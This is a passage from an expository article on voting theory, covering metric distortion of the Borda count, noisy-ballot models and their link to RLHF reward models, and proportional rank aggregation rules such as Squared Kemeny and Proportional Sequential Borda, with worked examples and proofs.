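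The Borda count's weakness here comes from how it uses the pairwise table, not from missing information. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) found a rule with a distortion of at most 3.8284 that uses only the share of voters who prefer each candidate to each other one. They also proved that no such rule can get below 3.1828 without randomness. With randomness, the limit for these rules is 3, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) lists the Borda count among the rules this limit applies to.

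Lotteries based on complete rankings can do better. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) report in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that the best known lottery has a distortion of 2.1248, and that none can guarantee less than 2.1126. They prove that a lottery over two candidates can always beat 3, though their general proof guarantees only a minute improvement. If one candidate has many first places, a simple formula gives a lottery with a useful improvement. In the five-voter example, this lottery elects A with a probability of 79 percent and B with 21 percent, which reduces the worst-case ratio from A's 7/3 to about 2.05. Many electorates would probably rather accept the higher ratio than let chance decide.

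### Noisy ballots carry more information

The worst cases for the Borda count rely on voters who barely distinguish between two candidates but all rank them the same way. Real voters in that position would often disagree or choose at random. Some recent papers therefore assume that ballots are noisy. A voter with utilities u and v for two candidates ranks the first above the second with probability

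1/(1 + e^(−β(u−v))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the Plackett–Luce model extends it to complete rankings. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a larger β means less noise. When β is 5, a voter orders a pair correctly 99 percent of the time if the utilities differ by 1, but only 62 percent of the time if they differ by 0.1. In a large electorate, the shares of voters who order a pair each way therefore contain some information about strength of preference.

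In the four-candidate example, the voters would now randomly order the three candidates worth nothing to them. With β at 5, each favourite gets about 4.99 points for every three voters and b gets 3.02, so b comes last instead of first.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that in large electorates with such ballots the Borda count's distortion is at most

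β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many candidates there are. This is about 5.07 when β is 5. An earlier limit, from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, is the square of half this expression. The new limit is much lower when there is little noise, at 10 instead of 25 for β = 10, but the old one is lower when β is below about 3.8. Gölz and colleagues also proved that the distortion is close to β or higher when β is large, so the new limit is nearly exact there. Plurality's distortion, by contrast, can grow with the number of candidates until there are about e^β of them, or 148 when β is 5.

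Alipour and Goyal's proof uses the fact that the winner's score is never below average. If the winner beats the best candidate head to head, its utility can't be too low. Otherwise, the argument depends on the average utility of the remaining candidates. If it is at least half the best candidate's utility, the winner needs a reasonable utility to score at least the average against them. If it is lower, the best candidate scores well against them, and the winner must score at least as well as the best candidate.

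This result depends heavily on the assumption about noise. If indifferent voters tend to put the best-known name second, or follow the order on the ballot paper, the errors no longer cancel out and a candidate like b can still win.

Noise helps less when utility depends on distance. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that if one candidate is r times as far from a voter as another, the odds that the voter ranks the nearer one higher are r^θ to 1. A larger θ means less noise. The Borda count's distortion stays below a fixed limit if θ is at most 2. For larger θ, it grows in proportion to m^(1−2/θ), which is √m when θ is 4. The distortion of Copeland's rule stays below a fixed limit for every θ they consider.

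### Borda scores in the training of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. They usually fit a single Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's answers, even when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this reward model ranks responses by Borda score if it can give any response any score and there are unlimited comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random. Strong preferences held by a few people can therefore count for too little. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly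 needs. The researchers also trained a reward model on a mixture of comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, it scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues measure the distortion of such methods, assuming that each user's comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that user's utilities. If training can change the language model freely, RLHF produces the Borda winner, so Alipour and Goyal's limit applies. In practice, developers restrict how far training can move the model from its starting point. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no limit that depends only on β, because the reward model fits frequent comparisons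 at the expense of rare ones, which may involve the responses the restricted model must choose between. The example with exponential growth relies on comparisons concentrated on responses the original model would almost never give, so it may overstate the danger in ordinary training. Nash learning from human feedback instead selects a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons. Its distortion is at most half of Alipour and Goyal's limit for the Borda count, with or without the restriction, and no method can guarantee less if each user makes only one comparison.

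## Giving each ranking a budget to spend

A rule that maximises total utility can leave a minority with nothing. Some voters have to lose when a group elects one person, but a full ranking has many places, and a rule can divide them among the voters.

A traveller might want hotels sorted 60 percent by price and 40 percent by user rating. The website must then combine two rankings of the same hotels into one list, using those weights. The same task comes up when a magazine ranks universities on several criteria, when researchers rank AI models by their results on different tests, and when a hiring committee ranks applicants without knowing who will accept an offer.

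To average the prices and ratings themselves, the website would have to decide how many dollars a rating point is worth. Prices run into the hundreds and lower is better, while ratings run from 0 to 10 and higher is better. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, give this as a reason to work from rankings, which need no common scale and are less sensitive to extreme values.

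### Why fixed weights are not enough

The obvious method is the weighted Borda count. Suppose two rankings of m candidates are exact opposites, with weights of 51 and 49 percent. The candidate in place k on the heavier ranking then has a score of

51(m−k) + 49(k−1) = 51m − 49 − 2k.

Each step down the heavier ranking lowers the score by 2 points. The weighted Borda count therefore returns the heavier ranking unchanged for any number of candidates. With three candidates, the scores are 102, 100 and 98.

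A traveller who moved the weight on price from 51 to 99 percent would see the same list throughout, but moving it from 51 to 49 percent would reverse it. Many people would accept this in an election, where a majority is supposed to prevail, but on a hotel website it defeats the purpose of having weights.

### Counting agreements

Lederer defines a proportional result by counting pairs of candidates. The agreement utility of an input ranking is the number of pairs that it and the output ranking put in the same order. If the output is BAC, the input ranking ABC has an agreement utility of 2, because both put A and B above C.

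There are m(m−1)/2 pairs in all. A ranking with share α of the weight should agree with the output on at least that share of them, rounded down:

agreement utility ≥ ⌊α × m(m−1)/2⌋.

Lederer calls this condition unanimous proportional justified representation, or uPJR. The name comes from committee elections, where a similar condition guarantees seats to a large enough group of voters who approve the same candidates. It is "unanimous" because it protects only identical rankings.

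The rounding is necessary because a pair cannot be split. With three candidates and opposite rankings at 51 and 49 percent, the exact shares are 1.53 and 1.47 pairs. Every output agrees with exactly one of the two rankings on each pair, so the utilities are whole numbers that add up to 3. uPJR requires at least 1 for each ranking, and the weighted Borda count violates this by giving 3 and 0. With ten candidates, uPJR requires agreement with the lighter ranking on at least 22 of the 45 pairs, and the weighted Borda count still agrees with it on none.

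uPJR is less demanding than it may sound. An output drawn at random would agree with any given ranking on half the pairs on average, so a ranking with little weight is in danger mainly when it runs against the others. The condition also says almost nothing about an ordinary election with many candidates. If 1,000 voters submit 1,000 different rankings of ten candidates, each ranking's share is 0.045 of a pair, which rounds down to zero. The guarantee matters most when a few rankings carry substantial weights, as on the hotel website.

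### Kemeny's rule and its squared version

Kemeny's rule maximises total agreement with the weighted input rankings, counted over pairs of items. A ranking with more than half the weight is in the majority on every pair, so the rule returns that ranking unchanged. A traveller who asked for 60 percent price, 30 percent reviews and 10 percent location would get the hotels in order of price.

Kemeny's rule can heavily favour one criterion even when that criterion has less than half the weight. Lederer and colleagues ranked cities by GDP per person (40 percent of the weight), air quality (30 percent) and sunshine (30 percent). Under Kemeny's rule, the top seven were the seven richest cities, in order of GDP per person. Zurich came third, although it was 23rd for sunshine.

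John Kemeny had proposed a second rule alongside the first in 1959. It minimises

sum over input rankings of weight × (number of disagreements with the output)².

Young and Levenglick set this version aside because it doesn't always elect a Condorcet winner. Lederer and colleagues revived it as the Squared Kemeny rule. Squaring gives one large disagreement more weight than several small ones, so the rule is less likely to ignore a ranking altogether. In the city example, Zurich falls to tenth place and Dubai, the sunniest city, rises from 11th to fifth.

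With only two input rankings, the rule is exactly proportional apart from rounding. Suppose the rankings disagree on d pairs, and the output disagrees with the first ranking on t of these and with the second on the other d−t. If the first ranking has weight α, the rule minimises αt² + (1−α)(d−t)², which is lowest at t = (1−α)d. The output therefore agrees with the first ranking on a share α of the disputed pairs. Lederer and colleagues tried this on six hotels in New Haven whose price and rating orders differed on 10 pairs. Each time they moved 10 percent of the weight from price to rating, one pair of neighbouring hotels changed places.

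They also prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies this property for two rankings, neutrality, continuity, and the consistency axiom for whole rankings that Young and Levenglick used to characterise Kemeny's rule.

With more than two rankings, proportionality can fail. Lederer's counterexample has five candidates:

| Weight | Ranking, best to worst | Disagreements with E, D, C, B, A | Disagreements with E, D, C, A, B |
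|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A, B, C, D, E | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | A, E, D, C, B | 4 | 3 |
| 30% | B, E, D, C, A | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | C, D, E, B, A | 3 | 4 |

The first ranking is entitled to agreement on one of the ten pairs, but Squared Kemeny returns E, D, C, B, A, its exact reverse. Swapping the last two candidates would give the first ranking its pair and would also bring the output closer to the second ranking. But the other two rankings both put B above A, so the swap would raise Squared Kemeny's objective from 20.2 to 20.4.

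The rule can also fail a ranking with more than 10 percent of the weight. Lederer and colleagues had already calculated that, with six candidates, it can return the reverse of a ranking that has about 17 percent of the weight and is entitled to two of the 15 pairs. For larger numbers of candidates m, Lederer constructs profiles in which a ranking is entitled to about m/5 pairs and gets none. These rankings have very small weights, around 0.8 percent with 50 candidates, so a website might tolerate the failure.

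A rule can easily guarantee one pair to every ranking entitled to one if nothing else matters. It can find the ranking with the least weight and return its reverse, which agrees with every other ranking on at least one pair. With five candidates there are 120 possible rankings, so the ranking with the least weight has at most 1/120 of the total and isn't entitled to any pair. Nobody would want to use this rule, but it provides a minimum guarantee that Squared Kemeny doesn't.

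Both of Kemeny's rules are also hard to compute. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with three voters, according to *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026), and Squared Kemeny is NP-hard with four equally weighted rankings. In practice, Lederer and colleagues computed Squared Kemeny reasonably quickly for up to 80 candidates when combining three to five random rankings.

### The Proportional Sequential Borda rule

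Lederer's solution is to let the weights change during the count. Each ranking starts with a budget of virtual money and pays whenever a candidate it supports is placed in the output. A ranking that has already had a lot of influence therefore has less to spend on the remaining places.

The Proportional Sequential Borda rule, or PSB, works as follows:

1. Give each ranking a budget equal to its weight times m(m−1)/2.
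2. For each candidate x in the set X of candidates still to be placed, calculate the weighted Borda score within X, U(b, x, X), using the rankings' current budgets as weights.
3. Put the candidate with the highest score in the next free place.
4. Charge the rankings for it. The candidate in place i costs m−i, and each ranking pays a share of this cost equal to its share of the candidate's score. If that is more than the ranking has left, it pays everything it has.
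5. Remove the candidate from X and return to step 2 until every candidate has a place.

If a ranking with budget b gives the chosen candidate u points among those remaining, its payment is therefore

the smaller of b and (m−i) × b × u / U(b, x, X).

Place i costs m−i because that is the most agreement utility any input ranking can gain from it. Putting a candidate there settles its order against the m−i candidates still to come. The points an input ranking gives the candidate equal the number of these pairs on which it agrees with the output, so the ranking's agreement utility is the sum of those points over all the places. The costs add up to (m−1) + (m−2) + ... + 0 = m(m−1)/2, which is also the total budget.

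In the five-voter example, the ABC ranking starts with a budget of 1.8 and the BCA ranking with 1.2. B has the highest score, 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2, so it goes first. This uses 2 units of budget, 0.86 from the ABC ranking and 1.14 from the BCA ranking. The ABC ranking has 0.94 left to put A ahead of C, while the BCA ranking has only 0.06 left to put C ahead of A. The output is B, A, C, as under the ordinary Borda count, but the two methods can give different results when the rankings are further apart.

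### Three candidates and two opposite rankings

Take the rankings ABC with 51 percent and CBA with 49 percent. There are three pairs, so the budgets are 1.53 and 1.47.

| Place | Scores | Placed | Cost | Paid by ABC | Paid by CBA | Budgets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 3.06, B 3.00, C 2.94 | A | 2 | 1.53 | 0 | 0 and 1.47 |
| 2 | C 1.47, B 0 | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.47 |
| 3 | | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0.47 |

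A wins first place by the same narrow margin as under the weighted Borda count. Only the ABC ranking gives A any points, so that ranking would have to pay the full cost of 2, but it has only 1.53 and spends it all. The CBA ranking then decides the next place alone, and the output is A, C, B. The agreement utilities are 2 for ABC and 1 for CBA, and uPJR requires at least 1 for each.

B comes last although it is second in both rankings, and some people will think it a better compromise than A or C. The output B, A, C would also give utilities of 2 and 1, so uPJR does not distinguish between the two outputs. PSB produces A, C, B because it fills the places one at a time from the top.

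When two rankings are opposite, PSB gives the next place to the top remaining candidate in the ranking with more money, and only that ranking pays. The scores change by equal steps from one end of the list to the other, so the highest score is always at one end.

### Five candidates and a 60/40 split

Lederer's main example is the five-candidate profile from the section on checking a tally, with 60 percent of the weight on A, B, C, D, E and 40 percent on D, E, A, C, B. Five candidates form ten pairs, so the rankings get budgets of 6 and 4, and each is entitled to agree with the output on that many pairs.

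A wins the first round with 32 points to D's 22. Of A's points, 24 come from the heavier ranking and 8 from the lighter one. A costs 4, so the heavier ranking pays 4 × 24/32 = 3 and the lighter one pays 1. Each now has 3 left, so the heavier ranking has lost its advantage.

| Place | Placed | Score | Cost | Paid by 60% ranking | Paid by 40% ranking | Budgets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 32 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
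| 2 | D | 12 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 and 0.75 |
| 3 | B | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 4 | E | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 and 0 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0 |

In the second round, D is first among the remaining candidates on the lighter ranking and third on the heavier one, so it scores 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 12 points, against 9 each for B and C and 6 for E. The lighter ranking pays most of D's cost. This leaves the heavier one with three times as much money in the third round, so B comes next in the combined ranking. Only C and E are left in the fourth round. The lighter ranking now has more money and prefers E, so E places ahead of C, although the lighter ranking can't cover the full cost of 1.

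The output is A, D, B, E, C, or x1, x4, x2, x5, x3 in Lederer's notation. The other rules give these results:

| Rule | Output | Agreement with 60% ranking | Agreement with 40% ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D, E | 10 | 3 |
| Weighted Borda | A, D, B, C, E | 8 | 5 |
| PSB | A, D, B, E, C | 7 | 6 |
| Required by uPJR | | 6 | 4 |

The ordinary weighted Borda count also satisfies uPJR here. It can combine rankings quite well when they partly agree, and its failures occur when rankings are nearly opposite. The two input rankings agree on three pairs, such as A above B, and disagree on seven. PSB agrees with the heavier ranking on four of the seven and the lighter one on three, the closest possible split to 60/40. Squared Kemeny requires the same split, so the PSB output is one of the rankings it could return.

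On the profile where Squared Kemeny fails, PSB also starts by putting E first, with 24 points to D's 22. The 10 percent ranking puts E last, so it pays nothing and keeps its whole budget of 1, while the other rankings spend part of theirs. C and D then tie for second place. Whichever wins the tie-break, A comes third, and the 10 percent ranking pays all it has left. The output agrees with that ranking on four pairs if C is second and on two if D is, more than the one pair it was entitled to.

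PSB is also much easier to compute than either of Kemeny's rules. Each round requires only computing a weighted Borda count and dividing the cost, which anyone can check with a spreadsheet. Lederer supports the rule with proofs and constructed examples but reports no tests on real data, so it is unclear how often PSB would change the lists that websites or committees use now.

### A set of payments that proves proportionality

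Lederer proves that a result is proportional by considering how its cost could be divided among the rankings. The idea comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. A set of projects is called priceable if its costs can be divided among the voters so that each voter pays only for projects they approve and pays no more than an equal share of the budget.

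The version for rankings is called rank-priceability. (*Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023) uses the term for a different condition on committees.) An output ranking is rank-priceable if there is some set of payments from the input rankings to its candidates that meets four conditions:

1. No ranking pays a negative amount, or pays more for a candidate than the points it gives that candidate among those not yet placed.
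2. No ranking pays more in total than its weight times m(m−1)/2.
3. The candidate in place i receives at most m−i.
4. All the payments together come to more than m(m−1)/2 − 1.

The first condition limits each ranking's payment to its benefit. A ranking gains one pair for each point it gives the placed candidate, so it never pays more than 1 per pair. In the five-candidate example, the 40 percent ranking puts D above the three other remaining candidates, gaining three pairs, and pays 2.25.

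The second condition keeps each ranking within its starting budget, so no ranking can buy more influence than its weight allows.

The third limits how much money can be spent on any one place. If many rankings support a candidate, they split its cost, and each has money left for later places.

The fourth requires the rankings to leave less than 1 unspent in total. Money left over suggests that some ranking got too little, because too few candidates were worth its money. In participatory budgeting, a rule can stop when nobody can afford another project, but here every candidate needs a place. Lederer therefore limits the leftover money and treats the costs as upper limits, so a candidate like A in the three-candidate example can receive less than its cost.

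These conditions imply uPJR. Write M for the number of pairs, m(m−1)/2, and take a ranking with weight α and agreement utility u.

- By the first condition, the ranking pays at most u in total, because the points it gives the candidates as they are placed add up to u.
- Its budget is αM, so it has at least αM − u left.
- By the second condition, no other ranking has overspent, so all the rankings together also have at least αM − u left.
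- By the fourth condition, they have less than 1 left, so αM − u < 1.

The agreement utility u is therefore greater than αM − 1. Since u is a whole number, it is at least αM rounded down, as uPJR requires.

Lederer proves that PSB's own payments always meet the four conditions, because the winner's score is never below the average (see the next section). In the 60/40 example, the rankings pay 5.75 and 4 out of a total budget of 10, so 0.25 is left. In the three-candidate example, 0.47 is left.

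### A proportional ranking that nobody wants

The proof doesn't use the third condition, but that condition excludes some very bad results. Suppose six rankings of equal weight list A, B and C in the six possible orders, always followed by D and then E. With 1/6 of the weight, each ranking is entitled to one of the ten pairs. The output D, E, A, B, C satisfies uPJR because all six rankings put D above E. But all six also put A, B and C above D and E, so the output contradicts a unanimous preference on six of the ten pairs.

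This output is not rank-priceable. D is in first place and can receive at most 4. E can receive nothing, since no ranking puts it above A, B or C. A can receive at most 2 and B at most 1. The payments therefore total at most 7 out of 10, leaving at least 3 unspent.

Without the third condition, each of the six rankings could pay 1 for D, making 6 in total for a candidate that costs 4. With suitable payments for A and B, they could spend all but 2/3 of their money, and the output would pass. uPJR has the same weakness, because all six rankings can count the same pair, D above E, as their own full share of the result. Lederer notes that uPJR is equivalent to a weaker set of conditions, which omits the third and changes the fourth to require only that each single ranking has less than 1 left.

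Every ranking that puts A, B and C first in any order, then D, then E, is rank-priceable, and PSB returns one of these. More generally, PSB satisfies the Pareto principle, meaning that it never puts y above x if every ranking puts x above y. This is because candidates never receive more than they cost, so the rankings always have enough money left for the remaining places. While both x and y remain, some ranking therefore has money, and x has a higher score than y.

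### Are all pairs worth the same?

Agreement utility gives a pair at the bottom of the list the same value as one at the top. But someone looking for a hotel may never read past the first few entries, so influence over the last ones is worth little. Aziz, Lederer and Sharara illustrate the problem in *Proportional Rank Aggregation with Generalized Kemeny Utilities* with six candidates and two opposite rankings, ABCDEF with 60 percent of the weight and FEDCBA with 40 percent. The output A, B, F, E, D, C agrees with the first ranking on 9 of the 15 pairs and with the second on 6, in proportion to their weights. However, the second ranking has no influence on the first two places.

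Aziz and colleagues therefore also weight each pair by the higher candidate's place in the output. In their example, a pair counts 16 if that candidate is first, and 8, 4, 2 or 1 if it is second, third, fourth or fifth. A ranking can get at most 129, so the entitlements are 77 and 51.

| Output | Pairs (9 and 6 required) | Weighted pairs (77 and 51 required) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, F, E, D, C | 9 and 6 | 112 and 17 |
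| A, F, B, E, C, D (PSB) | 9 and 6 | 93 and 36 |
| C, D, B, A, E, F | 10 and 5 | 77 and 52 |

PSB does better than the first output because the lighter ranking determines the second place instead of having no effect until the end. It still falls well short of 51. The third output, which Aziz and colleagues give as proportional under the new weights, starts with two candidates from the middle of both rankings and fails the original condition by one pair. An organiser therefore has to decide how much the top places matter before checking whether a result is proportional.

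Some profiles have no proportional output if the weights are too heavy at the top, meaning that being above one candidate in some place is worth more than everything available in the later places plus 1. Aziz and colleagues also extend PSB and rank-priceability to other ways of scoring each place. For weights like those in the example, the extended rule guarantees uPJR only if no place is worth more in total than all later places together plus 1. In the example, first place is worth up to 16 × 5 = 80 and the later places together are worth 49, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Another of their rules does give a guarantee for these weights, but it doesn't choose candidates by Borda score. They leave open which weights to use in practice.

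## How the average-score bound makes the budgeted rule proportional

A rank-priceable output gives every ranking its share of the pairs, so we can prove that PSB is proportional by checking that its own payments meet the four conditions. They might not if a winner has a low score, because its supporters then pay a high price for each point. Some might pay more than they gain, and others might run out of money. PSB mostly avoids this because it always places the Borda winner, whose score is never below average.

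### A minimum score in every round

Suppose k candidates remain. The next place costs k−1, the one after it k−2, and so on, so the open places cost k(k−1)/2 in total. PSB starts with exactly enough money for all the places and never collects more than a place costs, so the rankings still have at least k(k−1)/2 between them. With this money as the weight, the average score is at least (k−1)/2 times as much, and therefore

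winner's score ≥ k(k−1)²/4.

The single-ranking bound also carries over, so if any ranking has budget b, the winner has at least (k−1)b points.

In the 60/40 example with five candidates, the winner meets both bounds in every round:

| Candidates left | Total budget | Average score | Bound from the richest ranking | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 24 | A, 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | D, 12 |
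| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | B, 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | E, 0.75 |

B and E only just reach the single-ranking bound, because in each case the richer ranking supports the winner alone.

### Why no ranking pays more than it gains

Let U be the winner's score. A ranking with budget b that gives the winner u points pays at most (k−1)bu/U. Since U is at least (k−1)b, this is at most u, as the first condition requires.

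If a different rule placed C first in the first round of the example, C's score would be only 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16. The heavier ranking would contribute 12 of those points, so it would pay 4 × 12/16 = 3 but gain only two pairs.

The second and third conditions follow from how PSB charges rankings. PSB never charges a ranking more than it has left, so the ranking's total payments can't exceed its starting budget. The rankings' shares of a candidate's cost add up to that cost, so the total paid for the candidate can't exceed it, and the total is lower if any ranking has less left than its share.

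### Why less than one unit is left over

The fourth condition requires the rankings to spend all but less than 1 unit of their money, and here the average bound does the work. Suppose at least four candidates remain and the total budget is exactly k(k−1)/2, as it is at the start. No ranking gives the winner more than k−1 points, so a ranking with budget b owes at most

(k−1)² × b / U ≤ 4b/k.

With k at 4 or more, this is no more than b. Every ranking can therefore afford its share, and PSB collects the full cost of k−1. The remaining budget is

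k(k−1)/2 − (k−1) = (k−1)(k−2)/2,

which is the same formula with one candidate fewer. The argument repeats until three candidates remain, and the rankings then have exactly 3 units.

With three candidates, the amount a ranking owes may exceed its budget b. The place costs 2 and the winner's score U is at least 3, so a ranking that puts the winner first owes 4b/U, which can be as much as 4b/3. If U is 4 or more, every ranking can pay in full and 1 unit remains. If U is below 4, rankings that put the winner first spend their whole budget, and those that put the winner second pay 2b/U, which is more than b/2. Every ranking thus pays at least b/2 for each point it gives the winner. The payments total at least U/2, which is at least 1.5 units, so at most 1.5 remain. In the example with opposite rankings at 51 and 49 percent, A scored 3.06 and received 1.53 units.

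With two candidates, the place costs 1 unit, and the rankings that prefer the winner hold at least half the money. If they hold 1 unit or more, they pay the full cost and at most 0.5 units remain. If they hold less, they spend it all, which leaves at most half of 1.5 units. So PSB never leaves more than 0.75 units unspent. Lederer uses this bound to complete the proof that PSB is rank-priceable, and therefore proportional for single rankings.

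The figure of 3/4 can't be improved. Suppose the rankings ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA each have a quarter of the weight, and so a budget of 0.75 each. All three candidates score 3. If the tie-break picks A, the first two rankings spend their whole budgets. If it then picks B over C, the BCA ranking spends its 0.75, and the CBA ranking still has its whole budget.

The proof uses only the two lower bounds on the winner's score and the majority vote on the last pair, so the winner need not have the highest score. In the second round of the 60/40 example, B and C each scored 9, the minimum under both bounds. A rule that ranked either of them second and then continued as PSB does would also be rank-priceable.

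### What a group of rankings can expect

Proportionality for single rankings doesn't help voters who broadly agree but submit slightly different ballots. Lederer therefore also considers groups. Take any set of rankings with a combined share s of the weight, whether or not they resemble each other. PSB guarantees that

average agreement in the group ≥ (s/4) × m(m−1)/2 − 3/16.

The proof compares what the group pays with what it gets. As before, M is the number of pairs. Suppose k candidates remain, and a ranking with weight w and current budget b pays p for a candidate it gives u points.

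1. The payment is at most (k−1)bu/U, so bu ≥ pU/(k−1).
2. By the average bound, U/(k−1) is at least k(k−1)/4, so bu ≥ p × k(k−1)/4.
3. A ranking's budget never grows, so b is at most its starting budget, wM. Hence wMu ≥ p × k(k−1)/4.
4. Adding this up over all rounds and all members of the group gives sM times the average agreement on the left. On the right is the sum, over the rounds, of the group's payment times k(k−1)/4.
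5. The right side is smallest if the group spends its money as late as possible, when k is small. But PSB collects at most k−1 in a round, so the group can't save everything for the end. Lederer shows that if the group spends C in total, the right side is at least C(C+1)/4.
6. At most 3/4 of a unit stays unspent, so C is at least sM − 3/4. Substituting this, simplifying and dividing by sM gives the guarantee.

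The average bound enters at the second step. Without it, the winner's score could be so low that a payment bought almost no agreement.

In the 60/40 example, the proof guarantees the whole electorate an average agreement of at least 10/4 − 3/16, or about 2.3 pairs out of 10, while the actual average is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6. If we score each placed candidate with the starting budgets of 6 and 4, the four scores are 32, 18, 12 and 4, and their sum of 66 is ten times the average agreement. With the budgets the rankings had when each candidate was placed, the sum is 49.25. The third step of the proof drops this difference. Replacing each winner's score with the average score lowers the sum to 32.5, and the simplifications in the last two steps lower it to about 23.1.

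### Is a quarter of the pairs a good guarantee?

No rule can guarantee that its output agrees with the whole electorate on more than half of the pairs on average, because when two opposite rankings have equal weight, every output averages exactly half. Lederer concludes that PSB's guarantee of about a quarter is within a factor of two of the best possible.

But a rule can easily guarantee half if it has no other requirement to meet. It can take any ranking and its reverse, and return whichever agrees more with the ballots. Every input ranking agrees with one or the other on each pair, so the better of the two agrees with the ballots on at least half of the pairs on average.

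PSB sometimes falls short of this. Consider three candidates and these rankings:

| Weight | Ranking, best to worst | Starting budget | Budget after A is placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | A, B, C | 1.23 | 0 |
| 19% | C, B, A | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 20% | B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | C, A, B | 0.60 | 0.21 |

A scores 3.06, B 3.00 and C 2.94, so PSB puts A first. Because PSB charges supporters for their influence, the ABC ranking uses up its whole budget on A and has no influence on second place. C then beats B by 0.78 to 0.60, although 61 percent of the weight prefers B to C. The output A, C, B agrees with the rankings on an average of 1.41 of the three pairs, compared with 1.59 for its exact reverse, B, C, A.

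The guarantee also ensures that PSB's average agreement is at least about a quarter of the maximum, which Kemeny's rule achieves, because no output can agree with a ranking on more than M pairs. In the 60/40 example, it is 6.6, or 92 percent of the 7.2 under Kemeny's rule. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederer points out that in committee elections with approval ballots, no rule can combine strong proportionality with a comparable guarantee of total utility.

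### Recovering the missing factor of two

With many candidates, PSB guarantees the whole electorate close to half of the pairs. Lederer doesn't prove this, but it follows from the same average bound if we avoid the loss in the third step.

We compare each payment with the ranking's current budget rather than its starting budget. If a ranking spends a fraction f of its current budget when k candidates remain, then by the second step it gains at least f × k(k−1)/4 pairs. When f is small, it nearly equals the fall in the natural logarithm of the ranking's budget. We therefore need to know how far these logarithms must fall.

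The total budget drops from k(k−1)/2 to (k−1)(k−2)/2 in the round, so its logarithm falls by ln(k/(k−2)), which is at least 2/(k−1). The logarithm is a concave function, so by any point in the count, the rankings' own logarithms have fallen at least as far on average, weighted by their starting budgets, as the logarithm of the total. They may fall faster in some rounds than in others, but an early fall is worth more pairs than a late one, so the worst case is a fall that just keeps pace with the total. Each round then contributes about

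k(k−1)/4 × 2/(k−1) = k/2

pairs on average, out of the k−1 pairs that the round decides.

This slightly overstates the gain, because f isn't exactly equal to the fall in the logarithm. Since f is at most 4/k, multiplying by 1 − 4/k is enough to correct for the difference, which leaves (k−4)/2 pairs for each round with at least five candidates. Adding these up gives

average agreement of the whole electorate ≥ (m−3)(m−4)/4.

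With 50 candidates, this is 540.5 of the 1,225 pairs, or 44 percent, compared with 25 percent from Lederer's formula. As the number of candidates grows, the share approaches one half. Kemeny's rule can then achieve at most about twice PSB's average agreement, rather than four times. With fewer than about a dozen candidates, the correction is so large that Lederer's formula gives a better bound.

The argument also works for smaller groups. A group can't have more money than all the rankings have together, so its budget must start to fall once k(k−1)/2 drops below sM. With many candidates, the group's average agreement is therefore at least about s/2 of all pairs, twice the share that Lederer proves.

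### Comparison with Squared Kemeny

Lederer and colleagues had already proved a group guarantee for the Squared Kemeny rule. Their argument starts from a ranking chosen at random, which disagrees with any given ranking on about half of the pairs. With many candidates, its squared number of disagreements averages about M²/4. Some output must do at least this well across the weighted input rankings, and Squared Kemeny picks the output with the lowest average. A group with share s can account for at most the whole of that average, so its own average squared disagreement is at most about M²/(4s). Taking the square root, the group agrees with the output on at least a share

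1 − 1/(2√s)

of all pairs, apart from a term that becomes negligible as the number of candidates grows.

| Group's share of the weight | PSB, Lederer's bound | PSB, sharper bound | Squared Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

These are guaranteed shares of all pairs when there are many candidates. Lederer says that PSB has the stronger guarantee quantitatively as well as axiomatically, but under his own bound the quantitative claim holds only for groups with less than about 29 percent of the weight. The sharper bound raises that threshold to about 38 percent. PSB is still the better choice when the main aim is to protect small groups, because Squared Kemeny guarantees nothing to a group with a quarter of the weight or less.

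All these guarantees are weak for a group whose members nearly agree. With ten candidates, a ranking with 30 percent of the weight is entitled to 13 of the 45 pairs. If its voters change their ballots slightly, each in a different way, the group formula guarantees them an average of only about 3.2 pairs. PSB probably treats such a group much better, since voters with similar rankings support the same candidates and pay for them together. Lederer leaves stronger guarantees for groups of similar rankings to future work.

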